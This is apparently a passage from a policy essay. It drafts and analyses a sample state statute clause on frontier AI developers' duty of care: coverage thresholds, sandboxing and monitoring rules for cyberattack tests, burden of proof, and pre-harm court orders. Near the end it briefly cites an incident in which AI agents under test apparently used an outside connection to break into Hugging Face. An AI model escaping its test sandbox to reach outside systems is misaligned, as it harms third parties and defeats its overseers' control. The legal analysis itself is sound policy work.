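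> **(a) Coverage.** This section applies to a company that, together with its affiliates, has (1) trained a model with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, or (2) spent more than $1 billion developing general-purpose AI models in the past three years.
>
> **(b) Minimum conduct.** A company that tests whether a model can attack computer systems must (1) configure the test machines to block every outside connection that a written test plan does not allow; (2) monitor the test throughout; (3) keep a person on duty who can stop it; and (4) keep the logs for five years.
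>
> **(c) Reasonable care.** A company must also take reasonable care, when it trains, tests, uses or releases a model, to prevent the model from causing or materially contributing to serious harm. "Serious harm" means death, serious injury, unauthorised access to another person's computers, or more than $10 million in property damage. Compliance with (b) does not by itself prove reasonable care.
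>
> **(d) Factors.** A court must consider the likelihood and severity of the harm, as a competent developer would have judged them at the time; the cost and effectiveness of the available precautions; earlier incidents and warnings; and the practice of comparable developers. No factor is conclusive.
>
> **(e) Proof.** The attorney general must prove a violation. If a company violated (b), and serious harm of a kind that (b) aims to prevent followed, the court must presume that the company failed to take reasonable care unless the company proves otherwise.
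>
> **(f) Action before harm.** If the attorney general proves that an activity poses an unreasonable risk of serious harm, a court may order specific precautions or suspend that activity for up to 45 days, and may renew the order on new evidence. The more severe the harm, the lower the likelihood the attorney general must prove.
>
> **(g) Updates.** The Department of Technology must review (a) and (b) every year. After public comment, it may by rule raise or lower the numbers in (a) and revise the list in (b), so that this section continues to cover the developers whose models pose the greatest risk of serious harm and the precautions that competent developers use.

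A real statute would also need penalties, fuller definitions and a sentence preserving other legal claims.

| Part | Objection it answers | What remains contestable |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Companies can't tell whether the law applies, and small firms can't afford it | Cheap or distilled models from small companies stay outside |
| Minimum conduct | "Reasonable" tells engineers nothing | The list may age quickly, and it covers only one kind of test |
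| Reasonable care | A fixed list misses new dangers and rewards box-ticking | How far a developer should answer for criminals who use its model |
| Factors | Every court would have to start from nothing | The factors have no weights, and jurors may still judge with hindsight |
| Proof | The developer holds most of the evidence | Whether a minor breach of (b) should shift the burden |
| Action before harm | Damages come too late after a catastrophe | How small a likelihood is enough |
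| Updates | Numbers go out of date | Lobbying of the agency, and how much power a legislature may hand over |

The $100 million floor in (a) of the clause keeps small companies from falling under the computing test merely because 10^26 operations have become cheap. The spending test has no revenue condition, so it covers a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing. In (b), the word "configure" describes something engineers do, rather than a result of the kind that San Francisco's sewer permit required. Orders under (f) must name specific measures because in *LabMD* a court refused to enforce an order to be "reasonable".

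Paragraph (f) is likely to attract the most opposition. The FRONTIER Act would give similar power to the commerce secretary, who could restrict a model for 45 days on a preliminary finding and for 90 days on a full one. The secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing if the developer asked for one. An official can move faster than a judge but can also act for political reasons, and a developer would lose weeks of work before anyone independent heard its side. The sample clause instead gives the decision to a court from the start, which might be too slow for an attack that lasts two and a half days.

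The clause would make the state's case over the Hugging Face break-in much simpler. Lawyers would ask whether OpenAI's test plan allowed the connection the agents used, whether anybody was monitoring the test and who could have stopped it. The state wouldn't need to prove 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. If OpenAI had configured its machines properly and the agents had found a flaw no expert knew about, OpenAI would have complied with that part of (b), and the lawyers would argue about reasonable care instead.

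The clause would be much less useful if a stranger used a released model to make a weapon. Nothing in (b) applies to that case, so a court would have only the general duty and the four factors. A legislature could add a minimum requirement for such cases too, such as testing by outside biologists before release, but it would first have to decide what result should stop the release.
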